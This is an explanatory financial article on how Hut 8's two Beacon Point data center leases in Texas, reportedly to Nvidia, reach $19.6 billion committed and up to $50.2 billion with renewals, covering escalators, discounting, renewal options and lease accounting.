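# How the Nvidia–Hut 8 Beacon Point leases add up to as much as $50 billion

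## The campus, the two leases and the terms needed to read them

Beacon Point is a 1-gigawatt data center campus under construction in Nueces County, Texas, near Corpus Christi. Its developer is Hut 8, a Miami company that used to mine bitcoin and now builds sites for artificial intelligence (AI) computing. One tenant has leased the whole campus. Hut 8 has not named the tenant, but the Financial Times has identified it as the chip company Nvidia.

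The tenant holds two 15-year leases worth $9.8 billion each, for a total of $19.6 billion. Each lease also has three options to extend by five years, and if the tenant used all six, the total would rise to $50.2 billion. The "$50 billion" in headlines refers to this maximum. The tenant has committed to the $19.6 billion, subject to the leases' conditions. The other $30.6 billion depends on whether it extends the leases, which it would decide in the 2040s and 2050s.

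### From the first lease to the Nvidia report

Hut 8 (2026) announced the first lease, for about half the campus, on May 6. It declined to name the tenant (Bloomberg Law, *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center*, 2026), describing it only as a "high-investment-grade company". The shares rose more than 30 percent before the market opened (Sriram, *Hut 8 signs about $10 billion AI data center lease in Texas*, 2026).

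In June a Hut 8 subsidiary borrowed against that lease, selling $4.25 billion of bonds to pay for the first phase of construction. It priced the bonds on June 4 and closed the sale on June 9. On July 20 Hut 8 announced the second lease, with the same tenant taking the other half of the campus. On July 28 the Financial Times reported that the tenant was Nvidia. It cited five people familiar with the deal, according to Reuters' *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

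The figure of up to $50 billion in late-July coverage combines two leases, and Hut 8 signed only the second of them in July. It had publicly valued the first in May at up to $25.1 billion with all its options, about half the total. The second lease added another $9.8 billion of base rent and three more options. In July the Financial Times also named Nvidia as the tenant.

*Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (secwatch.observer, 2026) summarizes a December 1 filing about a further Hut 8 lease. That lease covers roughly 200 megawatts (MW) that already have power, so it is not for Beacon Point. The filing gives the base-term value of all Hut 8's AI leases as $35.4 billion. Subtracting the new lease leaves about $28.2 billion, roughly $1.6 billion more than Hut 8 gave in July for the same 1,330 MW of grid capacity. The increase is either at Beacon Point or at River Bend,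 Hut 8's other AI campus, in Louisiana. The Beacon Point terms given here are therefore those Hut 8 announced in May and July.

### The site and its two measures of size

The campus covers about 521 acres according to the bond announcement, or 525 according to the company's project page, Hut 8's *Beacon Point*, but the difference doesn't affect the rent. Hut 8 chose the site for its power and has an agreement with AEP Texas, the local electricity delivery company, to connect 1,000 MW to the grid. Quartr's *Hut 8 (HUT) Transaction presentation summary* (2026), which condenses the company's July investor slides, also lists six nearby power plants with a combined output of about 4,600 MW.

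Water is the more sensitive issue locally. The area was under Stage 3 drought restrictions when *Beacon Point AI* (Hofmann, 2026), a report for a Corpus Christi television station, covered the plan. Hut 8 plans to use a closed cooling loop, which contractors fill once with water from outside the county. The company expects that water to last four to seven years. City water would supply only restrooms, sinks and similar uses, at about 10,000 gallons a day for each phase.

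The campus has two phases, one per lease. Hut 8 expects each phase to involve about $8.5 billion of capital investment, covering "data center and compute infrastructure", and to create about 115 permanent jobs. The project page still describes the campus as "multi-tenant", which was the plan before one tenant leased all of it.

Announcements about the campus measure its size in two ways. Utility capacity is the power that the grid connection can supply to the whole site, 1,000 MW. IT capacity is the power available to the computers, 352 MW in each phase and 704 MW in total. The difference goes to cooling, losses as equipment steps the voltage down for the chips, and everything else in the buildings. Hut 8 plans for about 500 MW of utility capacity for each 352 MW of IT capacity, or 1.42 MW at the grid connection for every megawatt at the computers. This ratio reflects the capacity Hut 8 has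 set aside, which differs from what the site will draw on an ordinary day because the grid connection has to be big enough for the hottest afternoon of the year.

Beacon Point has 1 gigawatt of utility capacity and 704 megawatts of IT capacity. Either figure correctly describes the campus, but a comparison with another deal is misleading unless both use the same measure. The December lease should bring in $400 million a year on average for about 200 MW of utility capacity, or $2 million per megawatt. Each Beacon Point lease should bring in $655 million a year, or $1.31 million per megawatt of utility capacity, so the December lease pays about 50% more. Dividing by Beacon Point's IT capacity instead gives $1.86 million per megawatt, which makes the two deals look nearly alike.

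### From bitcoin mine to AI campus

Hut 8 first developed the land at Beacon Point for American Bitcoin, a mining company that it had carved out of its own business and that remains an affiliate. Hut 8 planned to secure a large grid connection quickly and use it to run bitcoin machines rather than AI.

Asher Genoot, Hut 8's chief executive, described the miner as a fallback in the *HUT Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on the day of the first lease. Genoot said nobody could be sure that an AI company would want the location, but Hut 8 could go ahead with development because "we knew we had another demand use case". He also called the approach free of speculative risk, which seems too strong because the fallback customer was Hut 8's own affiliate and its demand would have depended on the price of bitcoin. Still, his account fits the order of events in both of Hut 8's lease announcements,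 and it explains how Hut 8, a former miner, came to have a gigawatt of grid capacity to offer.

After the switch to AI, Hut 8 planned a first building with 224 MW of IT capacity, a size that suited the chips then on the market. It later redesigned the building to Nvidia's DSX reference architecture. A reference architecture is a supplier's published template for laying out power, cooling and racks to suit its equipment, and DSX is Nvidia's template for very large AI sites. Each rack in the DSX design draws much more power than one in the original plan, so the same building could hold 352 MW of IT capacity, 57 percent more, without extra land or a larger grid connection.

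Hut 8's figures suggest that floor space had limited how many computers the building could hold. Denser racks let Hut 8 add 128 MW of computers using grid capacity it already held. If the first phase had about 500 MW of utility capacity from the start, as "the same land and utility footprint" implies, then the original 224 MW of computers would have left more than half of it for cooling and other needs, far more than such a building should require.

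The redesign also accounts for a good part of the rent. Genoot told investors that it raised the base-term value of the first lease from $6.2 billion to $9.8 billion. The value per megawatt of IT capacity barely changed, from $27.7 million to $27.8 million, so the additional $3.6 billion came from fitting in more megawatts. The second lease also benefits from the denser design because it covers another 352 MW building.

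### Reading the leases

Both contracts are triple-net leases, under which the tenant pays the property's running costs, such as taxes, insurance and maintenance, on top of rent. If property tax rose by $5 million, the tenant would pay the increase and Hut 8 would collect the same rent. Genoot described the payments as "take-or-pay", meaning the tenant owes rent for the capacity whether or not it uses it.

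The base term is the first 15 years of each lease, which the tenant has committed to, subject to the lease's conditions. Hut 8 expects to hand over the first part of the first building in the third quarter of 2027, so that lease's base term should run to about 2042. A renewal option gives the tenant the right, but not the duty, to extend a lease. A tenant that wanted the first building only until 2047 would use one of its three five-year options and let the other two lapse.

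Rent rises every year by a percentage set in the lease, called the escalator. At Beacon Point the escalator is 3 percent, so a rent of $100 in the first year becomes $103 in the second and about $151 in the fifteenth.

Hut 8 uses "contract value" to mean the total rent it expects over a stated period. The total is not discounted, so $100 due in 2041 counts as much as $100 due in 2028, even though the earlier payment is worth more today. Both the $19.6 billion and the $50.2 billion are contract values.

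Net operating income, or NOI, is lease revenue less the property's unreimbursed operating costs, before overheads, depreciation and interest. A building that earns $100 in rent and needs $4 of repairs that the tenant does not cover has an NOI of $96. Hut 8 expects to have no unreimbursed operating costs at Beacon Point, so it gives the same figure, $9.8 billion, for each lease's contract value and its NOI. That is an average of $655 million a year once a building is in full operation. The NOI figure is a forecast, and Hut 8 warns in both lease announcements that it may incur operating costs it does not know of today. Profit would be well below NOI, because Hut 8 still has to pay its staff and the interest on its bonds.

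Quartr lists a "construction cost" at Beacon Point of $1.86 million per megawatt. That cannot be right, because the bonds for the first phase alone come to about $12 million per megawatt of IT capacity. The figure is almost certainly mislabeled average annual NOI per megawatt, since average annual NOI of $655 million divided by 352 MW is $1.86 million.

The last term, investment grade, describes a company that rating agencies consider relatively likely to pay its debts, with a rating of BBB− or higher (Baa3 on Moody's scale). Converge Digest, a trade publication, reports that the Beacon Point tenant is rated AA− or higher, at least six steps above that minimum. Few companies are rated that highly, and the rating matters a great deal to anyone who lends against 15 years of rent.

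Hut 8 describes the second lease as being on "substantially the same terms" as the first. The figures it has published bear that out:

| | First lease | Second lease |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 6, 2026 | July 20, 2026 |
| IT capacity | 352 MW | 352 MW |
| Utility capacity | about 500 MW | 500 MW |
| Structure | triple-net | triple-net |
| Base term | 15 years | 15 years |
| Escalator | 3% a year | 3% a year |
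| Base-term contract value | $9.8 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Average annual NOI | $655 million | $655 million |
| Renewal options | three of five years | three of five years |
| Contract value with all options | $25.1 billion | about $25.1 billion (half of the campus total) |
| First data hall due | third quarter of 2027 | second quarter of 2028 |

"Substantially" allows for differences in unpublished clauses, such as those on late delivery or termination. The only real difference in the published terms is the delivery date. The second building should open about nine months after the first, so its 15-year term will also end later, and the tenant will face its first renewal decision on one half of the campus before the other.

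## Calculating the $19.6 billion and $50.2 billion totals

Three figures from Hut 8's July announcement are enough to calculate both totals: an average NOI of $655 million a year per lease, a base term of 15 years and an escalator of 3 percent. The announcement did not include a year-by-year rent schedule, so the yearly rents below are estimates worked backwards from Hut 8's averages and totals.

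### The base term

Each lease averages $655 million a year for 15 years, or $9.825 billion, which Hut 8 gives as $9.8 billion. Two leases come to $19.65 billion, slightly above Hut 8's committed total of $19.6 billion. The $655 million is itself rounded, and a true average of $654.7 million would give every published figure after rounding.

The tenant will not pay $655 million in most years, though. Rent starts well below the average and finishes well above it. To find the starting point, call the first year's rent R. The second year's rent is then 1.03R, the third year's is 1.03²R, and the total S over n years is

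S = R + 1.03R + 1.03²R + … + 1.03ⁿ⁻¹R

Multiplying the whole line by 1.03 moves every term one year along. Subtracting the original line from the new one then cancels everything except the two ends, which leaves 0.03S = 1.03ⁿR − R, or

S = R × (1.03ⁿ − 1) / 0.03

Over 15 years, the total rent is 18.60 times the first-year rent, R, compared with 15 times if there were no escalator. Dividing each lease's $9.825 billion total by 18.60 gives a first-year rent of about $528 million. After 14 annual increases, the rent reaches $799 million in year 15, about 50% more than in the first year.

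Annual rent does not exceed the $655 million average until the ninth year. Hut 8's reported revenue may not match these payments, because US accounting rules normally require a landlord to spread fixed rent evenly over the term. Hut 8 could report about $655 million in revenue from a building in its first full year while the tenant pays $528 million. The $127 million difference would be a non-cash accounting entry, and it would reverse in the later years, when rent is above the average.

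The formula also treats each building as complete from its first day. Hut 8 will hand over one data hall at a time, and it describes the $655 million as the amount "upon stabilization," meaning once the building is in full operation, so rent in the first months will be lower than the formula suggests. The years are lease years. The second building should open about nine months after the first, so year 1 of its lease will overlap with year 2 of the first building's lease.

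### Adding the renewals

If the tenant uses every option, each lease runs for 30 years. If the rent also keeps rising by 3 percent a year, the multiplier becomes 47.58 and each lease totals $25.1 billion. Doubling the unrounded figure gives $50.26 billion, $60 million more than Hut 8's $50.2 billion. Hut 8 may have doubled the rounded $25.1 billion, which would explain the gap.

The total builds up like this if the tenant renews both leases each time:

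| Stage | Lease years | Total per lease | Campus total | Added to the campus total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base terms | 1–15 | $9.8 billion | $19.65 billion | |
| First renewals | 16–20 | $14.2 billion | $28.4 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Second renewals | 21–25 | $19.3 billion | $38.5 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Third renewals | 26–30 | $25.1 billion | $50.3 billion | $11.7 billion |

Each five-year renewal costs about 16 percent more than the one before it for the same buildings. The last renewal accounts for 23 percent of the maximum total, although it covers only a sixth of the time.

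Other totals are possible because each lease has its own renewal options. A tenant that kept one building for 30 years and left the other after 15 would pay about $35 billion.

Behind those totals are the following rents:

| Lease year | Rent per lease | Rent per megawatt of IT capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $528 million | $1.50 million |
| 15 | $799 million | $2.27 million |
| 16 | $823 million | $2.34 million |
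| 30 | $1,245 million | $3.54 million |

In this calculation, the rent rises 3 percent from year 15 to year 16, the first renewal year, as it does in any other year.

Hut 8's $50.2 billion total is about $11 billion more than the $39.3 billion you get by multiplying the published average rent of $655 million a year by 30 years and two leases. The difference arises because that average covers only years 1 to 15, and rent rises 3% a year. Rent in each renewal year is therefore 1.558 times (1.03¹⁵) the rent 15 years earlier. Each lease brings in $9.8 billion over the first 15 years and $15.3 billion over the second 15, when rent averages just over $1 billion a year.

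The same number can be used to check the whole calculation. The 30-year total should be 2.558 times the base-term total (1 for the first 15 years plus 1.558 for the next 15), and $9.825 billion × 2.558 is $25.1 billion.

Quartr's *Hut 8 (HUT) Corporate presentation summary* (2026), a digest of the slides for the first lease, puts average annual NOI at $837 million if the tenant uses all its options, which is $25.1 billion divided by 30 years. This third average is higher than the $655 million figure only because it includes the later years, when rents are higher.

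### The rent after year 15

The match between $25.1 billion and the formula implies that the 3 percent rent increase continues through the renewals, but this is an inference from the arithmetic. Hut 8's July announcement gives the number of renewal options, the length of each and the potential total, but not the rent for a renewal period. Quartr's summary lists the options and the escalator but does not specify whether the escalator applies to renewals.

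Landlords and tenants have several common ways to price a renewal, so it is worth seeing how well each would fit. All of the following start from the same $19.65 billion for the base terms:

| Assumed rent in years 16–30 | Campus total over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Starts again at the year-1 rent, then rises 3% a year | $39.3 billion |
| Stays at the year-15 rent | $43.6 billion |
| Rises 2% a year | $47.8 billion |
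| Catches up at the start of each option, then stays flat for five years | $48.5 billion |
| Rises 3% a year without a break | $50.3 billion |
| Hut 8's published total | $50.2 billion |

Only the unbroken 3 percent rise comes close to the $25.1 billion per lease that Hut 8 published. Even a slightly different renewal escalator would miss that figure, since 2.9 percent would produce $25.0 billion and 3.1 percent would produce $25.3 billion.

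So Hut 8 almost certainly used 3 percent throughout when it calculated the total, but it is less certain that the lease requires 3 percent. Many commercial leases set the renewal rent at the market rate at the time, and a landlord with such a clause would still have to assume a future rent to publish a 30-year total. The obvious assumption would be that the existing escalator continues, which would give the same total as a lease that required 3 percent.

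Hut 8's next lease is a second test of its method. On December 1, Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with an unnamed AI developer. According to secwatch.observer, that lease also has a 3 percent escalator, and two ten-year options would raise its value to about $21.3 billion. For 18 years, the formula's multiplier is 23.41, which gives a first-year rent of about $307 million. For 38 years, the multiplier is 69.16, which gives the published total of $21.3 billion.

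Hut 8 evidently calculates its option totals the same way from lease to lease. The leases may share a standard clause. On the call about the first Beacon Point lease, Hut 8's management told investors they would see "the consistency in how we structure these transactions". But Hut 8 could also be using a standard assumption in its press releases, so the December lease doesn't show which explanation is right.

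The wording of the July announcement suggests a fixed escalator. Hut 8 attaches one condition to the $50.2 billion, "if all options are exercised", and a total that also depended on market rents in the 2040s should come with a second. This is an inference from a press release, and the lease itself could contradict it. If the escalator is fixed, the tenant already knows that year 16 will cost about $823 million per building and can compare that price with the market before deciding whether to renew. If rents reset to market, the $30.6 billion of renewal rent is Hut 8's forecast rather than an agreed amount.

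### Why rent and NOI give the same total

Because the tenant pays the running costs, Hut 8 reports $9.8 billion as both the contract value and the NOI of each lease. The rounding in the published figures allows for at most about $32 million in unreimbursed operating costs over the base term, or a little over $2 million a year for a building that should earn more than $500 million a year. A contract value that rounds to $9.8 billion must be below $9.85 billion, and an average annual NOI that rounds to $655 million must be at least $654.5 million, or $9.8175 billion over 15 years.

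Quartr's summary extends this to the renewals, with cumulative NOI of $25.1 billion over 30 years, equal to the full contract value. This is a stronger assumption, because it means Hut 8 will bear almost no operating costs even when the buildings are 25 or 30 years old. NOI also would not include every cost of an ageing building. Replacing a worn-out cooling plant is normally capital spending, which landlords record separately from operating expenses, so Hut 8 could pay for one without reducing its NOI.

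The overheads left out of NOI can be large. *Power-first execution model compounds across the Company's first two AI data center* (2026), Hut 8's second-quarter results release, reports general and administrative expenses of $76.1 million for the quarter. At that pace they would come to about $304 million a year, or 29 percent of the combined first-year rent from both Beacon Point leases. These expenses support the whole company, including its bitcoin business, so only part of them should be charged to the campus.

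NOI also leaves out depreciation, the yearly charge for using up a building. Hut 8 has not published a depreciation figure for Beacon Point. As a rough illustration, if the first building cost only the $4.25 billion that Hut 8 borrowed in June, and Hut 8 wrote that off evenly over 25 years, the charge would be $170 million a year, about a quarter of average NOI. Hut 8 would then subtract interest on the debt and income tax.

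NOI is still useful for comparing leases because it doesn't depend on how each landlord has financed its buildings. But Hut 8 warns that other companies may define the term differently, which limits comparisons outside its own portfolio.

### Checking the rent per megawatt

Rent per megawatt is a useful check on whether the totals are plausible. Beacon Point's rent averages $1.86 million a year per megawatt of IT capacity, or about $155 per kilowatt per month, the unit data center landlords often use. In the first year, it is $125 per kilowatt per month.

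Hut 8's River Bend campus in Louisiana is the closest comparison because its lease also has a 15-year base term. EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026) reports that the lease covers 245 MW for $7 billion, or $1.90 million per megawatt a year. Beacon Point is about 2 percent cheaper. Hut 8 leased the two campuses within eight months of each other at nearly the same price per megawatt, which suggests that the $9.8 billion is not unusual for the company.

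Averages are less reliable for comparing leases of different lengths. The December lease has an 18-year base term, so its $400 million average includes three more years of rises than the Beacon Point average. This explains a little of the December lease's premium per megawatt of utility capacity, which is 53 percent on the averages but about 46 percent in the first year ($1.54 million against $1.06 million).

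### Misreadings of the $50.2 billion

The tenant has committed to $19.6 billion, or 39 percent of the $50.2 billion total, subject to the leases' conditions. The most common mistake is to treat the full $50.2 billion as promised. The first reports avoided this. Bloomberg Law valued the May lease at "at least $9.8 billion" and gave $25.1 billion only as the total if the tenant used all three extensions. Hut 8's July headline gave the committed $19.6 billion, and the $50.2 billion appeared further down the page. But later that month, Reuters' headline about Nvidia called the deal a "$50 billion lease".

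The rent would arrive over many years. If the tenant renewed everything, the last payment would be due in about 2058, and the whole campus would never bring in more than about $2.5 billion in a year. In a note for S&P Global, Verma and Mohanty (2026) report that analysts on average expect Hut 8's digital infrastructure business to have revenue of $5 million in 2026, $239 million in 2027 and $1.2 billion in 2028. Those forecasts cover River Bend as well as Beacon Point.

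The total also does not measure profit, as explained above, and it adds dollars from different decades without discounting them.

The $50 billion is rent for the use of a building with power and cooling, in which the tenant can run computers. Some readers may take it for the price of the chips, especially with Nvidia's name attached, and Bloomberg Law's description of the first lease as a deal "to provide computing power" could encourage this. If the tenant is Nvidia, as the Financial Times reported, Nvidia pays Hut 8, whereas in a chip sale Nvidia would receive the money.

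### Changes since July

Hut 8 gave running totals for all its AI leases in its May and July announcements. Those totals are consistent with each other but not with the December totals.

| | May 6 | July 20 | December 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-term value of all AI leases | $16.8 billion | $26.6 billion | $35.4 billion |
| New lease | $9.8 billion | $9.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Value without the new lease | $7.0 billion | $16.8 billion | $28.2 billion |

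Hut 8 (2026) put the portfolio at about $16.8 billion in May, which was River Bend's $7 billion plus the first Beacon Point lease. Adding the second Beacon Point lease gives the $26.6 billion Hut 8 published in July. The December total should then have been $33.8 billion, about $1.6 billion less than the figure Hut 8 gave.

A misprint is unlikely, because Hut 8 said the December lease raised the total by 26 percent, which matches an increase from about $28.1 billion to $35.4 billion. An increase from July's $26.6 billion to $35.4 billion would be 33 percent.

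EconoTimes also noticed the mismatch but gave no cause. It reports that Hut 8 still used $26.6 billion in its November 4 quarterly filing, so the third-quarter accounts cannot explain the change. Hut 8 either made the change between November 4 and December 1 or first counted it then. Its utility capacity rose from 1,330 MW to 1,530 MW, exactly the 200 MW added by the new lease, which rules out an extra site of any size.

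A longer base term at Beacon Point is one possible explanation. Year 16 would cost $823 million per lease, so one more committed year on both leases would add $1.65 billion, almost exactly the missing amount. Two more years on one lease would add $1.67 billion, which fits equally well. Three more years at River Bend would add about $1.8 billion, slightly too much even after allowing for rounding.

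Hut 8's NOI figures also fit a longer term better than a higher rent. Spreading an extra $1.6 billion over the existing 15 years would add about $107 million to annual NOI. Adding that and the December lease's $400 million to July's figure of more than $1.75 billion would give at least $2.26 billion, which Hut 8 would probably have rounded to $2.3 billion. It gave about $2.2 billion. That is consistent with an extra year on each Beacon Point lease, which would raise the campus average by only about $20 million.

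The totals with options are harder to reconcile with this explanation. According to secwatch.observer, all of Hut 8's AI leases would be worth about $89.1 billion if every tenant used every option. Subtracting $21.3 billion for the December lease and $50.2 billion for Beacon Point leaves $17.6 billion for River Bend. A $7 billion lease extended to 30 years with 3 percent rises would be worth $17.9 billion, so if River Bend follows that pattern, Beacon Point's maximum has hardly changed since July. But a 16-year base term followed by three full options would run for 31 years, and the extra year would add about $2.6 billion to the campus maximum. The explanation therefore works only if the parties shortened an option when they lengthened the base term, or if Hut 8 left its maximum out of date, both of which are possible but not obvious things to do.

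An extra committed year is therefore only a hypothesis, and Hut 8's July terms remain the ones to use for Beacon Point. Under those terms, $19.6 billion is committed, and the total could reach $50.2 billion if every option is exercised. If both leases did include an extra committed year, the committed total would rise to about $21.3 billion. The maximum would still be $50.2 billion, so the part that depends on renewals would fall from $30.6 billion to about $28.9 billion.

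## What the renewal options are worth

The tenant alone decides whether to renew, so Hut 8 cannot count on the rent from years 16 to 30. Each lease can end after 15, 20, 25 or 30 years, independently of the other, so there are 16 possible outcomes for the campus. The options run in sequence, and a tenant that lets the first one lapse loses the other two. Renewing once therefore also keeps the tenant's right to decide again five years later.

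### Discounting the rent

Present value is what a future payment is worth today, given that money in hand can earn interest. Hut 8 already makes this adjustment for the offices, mining sites and data centers it rents from others. Its second-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), lists $44.0 million of future rent on them but puts the liability at $30.4 million.

Call the first year's rent R, the yearly increase g and the interest rate r. If the tenant pays at the end of each year, the rent for year k is R(1 + g)ᵏ⁻¹, and dividing it by (1 + r)ᵏ gives its value on the day the lease starts. Adding up n years gives the growing-annuity formula:

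PV = R / (r − g) × [1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + r))ⁿ]

The derivation is the same as for the undiscounted total, with (1 + g) / (1 + r) as the multiplier.

For the whole campus, R is about $1.057 billion and g is 3 percent. The interest rate is a matter of judgment. One possible choice is 6.129 percent, the rate on the first-phase bonds, because investors accepted it on a loan that this rent will repay. At that rate, $100 due in 15 years is worth $41 today, and $100 due in 30 years is worth $17. The term in brackets is 0.362 for 15 years and 0.593 for 30, so the base terms are worth about $12.2 billion and all 30 years about $20.0 billion.

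That rate is probably too low for the renewal years. The bonds fall due in November 2042, around the end of the first lease's base term, so their buyers were not pricing rent from the 2040s and 2050s. The buyers also have first claim on the building, and Hut 8, as owner, gets what is left. In the same quarterly report, Hut 8 discounts its own rents at a higher average rate of 10.6 percent, its estimate of what it would pay to borrow against collateral.

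| | Undiscounted | At 6.129% | At 10.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base terms | $19.65 billion | $12.2 billion | $9.1 billion |
| First renewals | $8.7 billion | $3.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Second renewals | $10.1 billion | $2.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Third renewals | $11.7 billion | $2.2 billion | $0.7 billion |
| All 30 years | $50.3 billion | $20.0 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Renewals as a share of the total | 61% | 39% | 26% |

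(Some columns do not add exactly because of rounding.)

The third renewal is the largest in future dollars but the smallest in present value, because rent grows at 3 percent a year and the discount rates are more than twice that. Thirty years of rent discounted at 10.6 percent is worth about as much as the first 15 years discounted at 6.129 percent. It would also be reasonable to discount the committed rent at the bond rate and the optional rent at the higher rate, which gives $15.3 billion.

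These values are as of the day rent starts, assuming both buildings open together. Discounting to December 2026 instead, with the buildings opening on Hut 8's schedule, would lower the bond-rate figures by about 6 percent. Counting rent as paid monthly rather than once at year-end would add back about 3 percent.

### Allowing for the chance that the tenant leaves

The $20.0 billion still assumes that the tenant exercises every renewal option. To allow for doubt, we can multiply the rent from each renewal by the chance that the tenant gets that far. If each renewal has a 50 percent chance, given that the tenant took the one before, the first counts at 50 percent, the second at 25 percent and the third at 12.5 percent. The expected rent is then $19.65 billion plus $4.4 billion, $2.5 billion and $1.5 billion, or about $28 billion.

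The 50 percent and the other probabilities below are invented. Nobody has published a real estimate for these leases, and the table only shows how much the answer depends on the guess.

| Assumed chance of each renewal | Chance that a given lease runs 30 years | Expected rent, undiscounted | Expected present value at 6.129% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | $28.0 billion | $14.6 billion |
| 80% | 51% | $39.1 billion | $17.4 billion |
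| 90% | 73% | $44.3 billion | $18.6 billion |

Even a tenant with a 90 percent chance of renewing each time has more than a one-in-four chance of leaving a given building before year 30.

Whether the tenant decides on the two buildings together or separately doesn't change the expected rent, but it does change the odds of reaching the full $50.2 billion. With a 50 percent chance of each renewal, those odds are one in eight if the tenant always makes the same choice for both buildings and one in 64 if the decisions are independent. The actual odds are probably closer to one in eight, because the same company would be deciding on two nearly identical buildings within about nine months.

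### Why the options favor the tenant

The renewal options mostly benefit the tenant, though rent in years 16 to 30 would be good for Hut 8. Hut 8 lists the renewals under "Upside Economics" in its July announcement, and BTW Media, a technology news site, also calls them upside, which is generous.

Suppose the 3 percent escalator continues, as Hut 8's totals imply, so that the rent in year 16 is $823 million per building. Suppose also, for illustration, that the market rent by then is equally likely to be $200 million higher or lower. Without a renewal option, Hut 8 would charge the market rent, which would average $823 million. With the option, the tenant renews at $823 million if the market rent is higher. If the market rent is lower, the tenant leaves, or threatens to leave and gets the rent cut, and Hut 8 receives $623 million. Hut 8's average falls to $723 million, so the option costs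 it $100 million a year per building.

The example leaves out the expense of finding a new tenant and the months a building might stand empty, both of which give a landlord reason to want a renewal. But Hut 8 could offer an extension in 2042 without having promised one in 2026. In return for the promise, it presumably got the tenant to sign or to pay a higher rent in the base term. If the lease instead resets renewal rent to the market rate, the option costs Hut 8 much less, because the tenant has secured only the right to stay.

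For the same reason, if the tenant left, Hut 8 would lose the difference between the contract rent and whatever the next tenant paid, plus the cost of the changeover, rather than the $7.8 billion present value of the renewal rent at the bond rate. Hut 8 would still own the buildings and the grid connection, and it could lease them to someone else.

Shorter renewal options are worth more to a company that doesn't know what its computers will need. The Beacon Point tenant can renew for five years at a time, while the tenant in Hut 8's December lease would have to commit to ten.

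### What would decide a renewal in the 2040s

The December lease is the best evidence that the renewal rent could turn out to be below market. That tenant should pay about $1.54 million per megawatt of utility capacity in its first year. Beacon Point's rent starts at $1.06 million and rises 3 percent a year, so it does not reach $1.54 million until year 14. In year 16 it would be $1.65 million, only 7 percent more than the December tenant's first-year rent. Market rents would have to grow by just 0.5 percent a year for 15 years to catch up.

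The comparison makes Beacon Point look somewhat better than it should. The December tenant may be paying extra for speed, since its power is already connected and its building is due in the second quarter of 2027. It may also be paying extra because its credit is weaker than that of a company rated AA− or higher. In 2042 the first Beacon Point building would be 15 years old, and if inflation averaged 2 percent, its tenant would be paying 16 percent more in real terms in year 16 than in year 1.

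**Connected power.** A tenant that leaves Beacon Point gives up a gigawatt of grid capacity, because the agreement with AEP Texas belongs to Hut 8. That would be a serious loss today, since BTW Media reports that large projects can wait years for a connection. Hut 8's dealings with its affiliated miner, American Bitcoin, give a rough idea of the price of connected power. Alongside the December lease, secwatch.observer lists up to about $461 million in payments under an amended hosting contract with American Bitcoin and a notice to remove about 200 MW of machines. Hut 8 is probably paying its affiliate to clear the site, in which case it may spend more than a year of the new lease's average rent to free the power.

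Fifteen years is long enough for a shortage to end, though. At the end of June, Hut 8 alone reported 7,830 MW of possible sites that it had not started to build, more than seven times the size of Beacon Point. Most of that was still at the earliest stage of assessment, and much of it may never get built, but other developers are looking for sites too. Some new data centers may not need the grid at all. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA’s Reported $50B Lease and the Nuclear-Powered AI Factory* describes a plan by the reactor company Aalo Atomics and the data center developer Crusoe to put 50 MW nuclear plants at data centers by the end of 2029. The article reasonably treats that date as ambitious, but the plants could be a decade late and still be ready before the tenant first has to decide whether to renew.

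The cost of moving favors renewal, though less than it seems to. A tenant with hundreds of megawatts of working computers would need another site for them and would lose income while they were switched off. But AI computers wear out or become uneconomic much faster than buildings do, so the tenant will replace its machines several times in 15 years. It could time the last replacement for the end of the lease, install the new machines elsewhere and run the old ones at Beacon Point until the final day. If the replacement falls due two or three years earlier, the tenant will have nearly new equipment in the building when it has to decide, and a five-year extension will look much more attractive.

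The building's value for later hardware is the hardest part to judge. Data Center Frontier expects that the campus could remain valuable for decades but that its power density and cooling will need repeated upgrades. Beacon Point was already redesigned for denser racks before it was built, which shows that the land and the grid connection can support very different generations of hardware. The redesign is weaker evidence about the finished building, because changing a drawing costs far less than replacing pipes and electrical gear in a working data hall.

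Whether the tenant renews could depend on who pays for such a refit. Under the triple-net terms, the tenant pays the running costs, but Hut 8 has not said in its announcements who would pay to replace the cooling system if new chips need a different one. If the tenant has to pay, it will add the cost of the refit to the rent and compare the total with the price of a new building. Hut 8 could offer to pay in return for a renewal, but it would then keep less of the $823 million.

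On this evidence, the first renewal looks more likely than not, mainly because the price is close to what companies already pay. Predicting the third is close to a guess, because the tenant would be renewing a lease on a building nearly 25 years old, at about $1.1 billion a year, to house computers that nobody has designed yet.

### How the accounts treat the options

Both landlord and tenant have to decide how long a lease is before they can record it. The US accounting standard, ASC 842, counts the period that the tenant cannot cancel and adds an optional period only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to use it. The standard gives no percentage, but the threshold is high, and it is not enough for a renewal to be more likely than not.

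The test depends on the tenant's economic incentives, which are much the same as those above: how the renewal rent compares with the market, what the tenant has spent on improving the building, what a move would cost and how much its business depends on the site. Both sides first apply the test when the landlord makes the building available, which should be in the third quarter of 2027 for the first Beacon Point lease. The tenant must reassess if it later does something that changes its incentives, such as paying for a major refit. The landlord generally reassesses only when the tenant exercises an option or the two sides change the lease.

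Whether a renewal counts as reasonably certain affects the reported figures, even though no extra cash changes hands. If Hut 8 spreads the first building's rent evenly over the lease term, as landlords normally do, a longer term means higher reported revenue in the early years. Assuming the 3 percent escalator continues, counting one renewal would raise revenue in the first full year from $655 million to about $710 million, and counting all three would raise it to about $838 million. The tenant would also have to record a larger liability. Neither company is likely to count a renewal at the outset, because in 2027 they can know little about what hardware will be in use in 2042.

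Hut 8 keeps the optional rent separate in its second-quarter report. It values the second lease over a "15-year initial term", then adds that the options "could increase its potential value". The values with and without the options both appear in management's discussion of the business. The lease note in the financial statements covers only property that Hut 8 rents from others. Hut 8 does not say whether the Beacon Point tenant is reasonably certain to renew, and it did not yet have to make that judgment because neither building was open.

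The report also gives no notice period for the options and no conditions the tenant must meet to use them, and neither does the July announcement. The report does describe the renewal terms of a far smaller contract, under which Hut 8 manages a bitcoin site at King Mountain, Texas, for about $1.5 million a year. That agreement runs for ten years, then renews one year at a time unless either side gives written notice.

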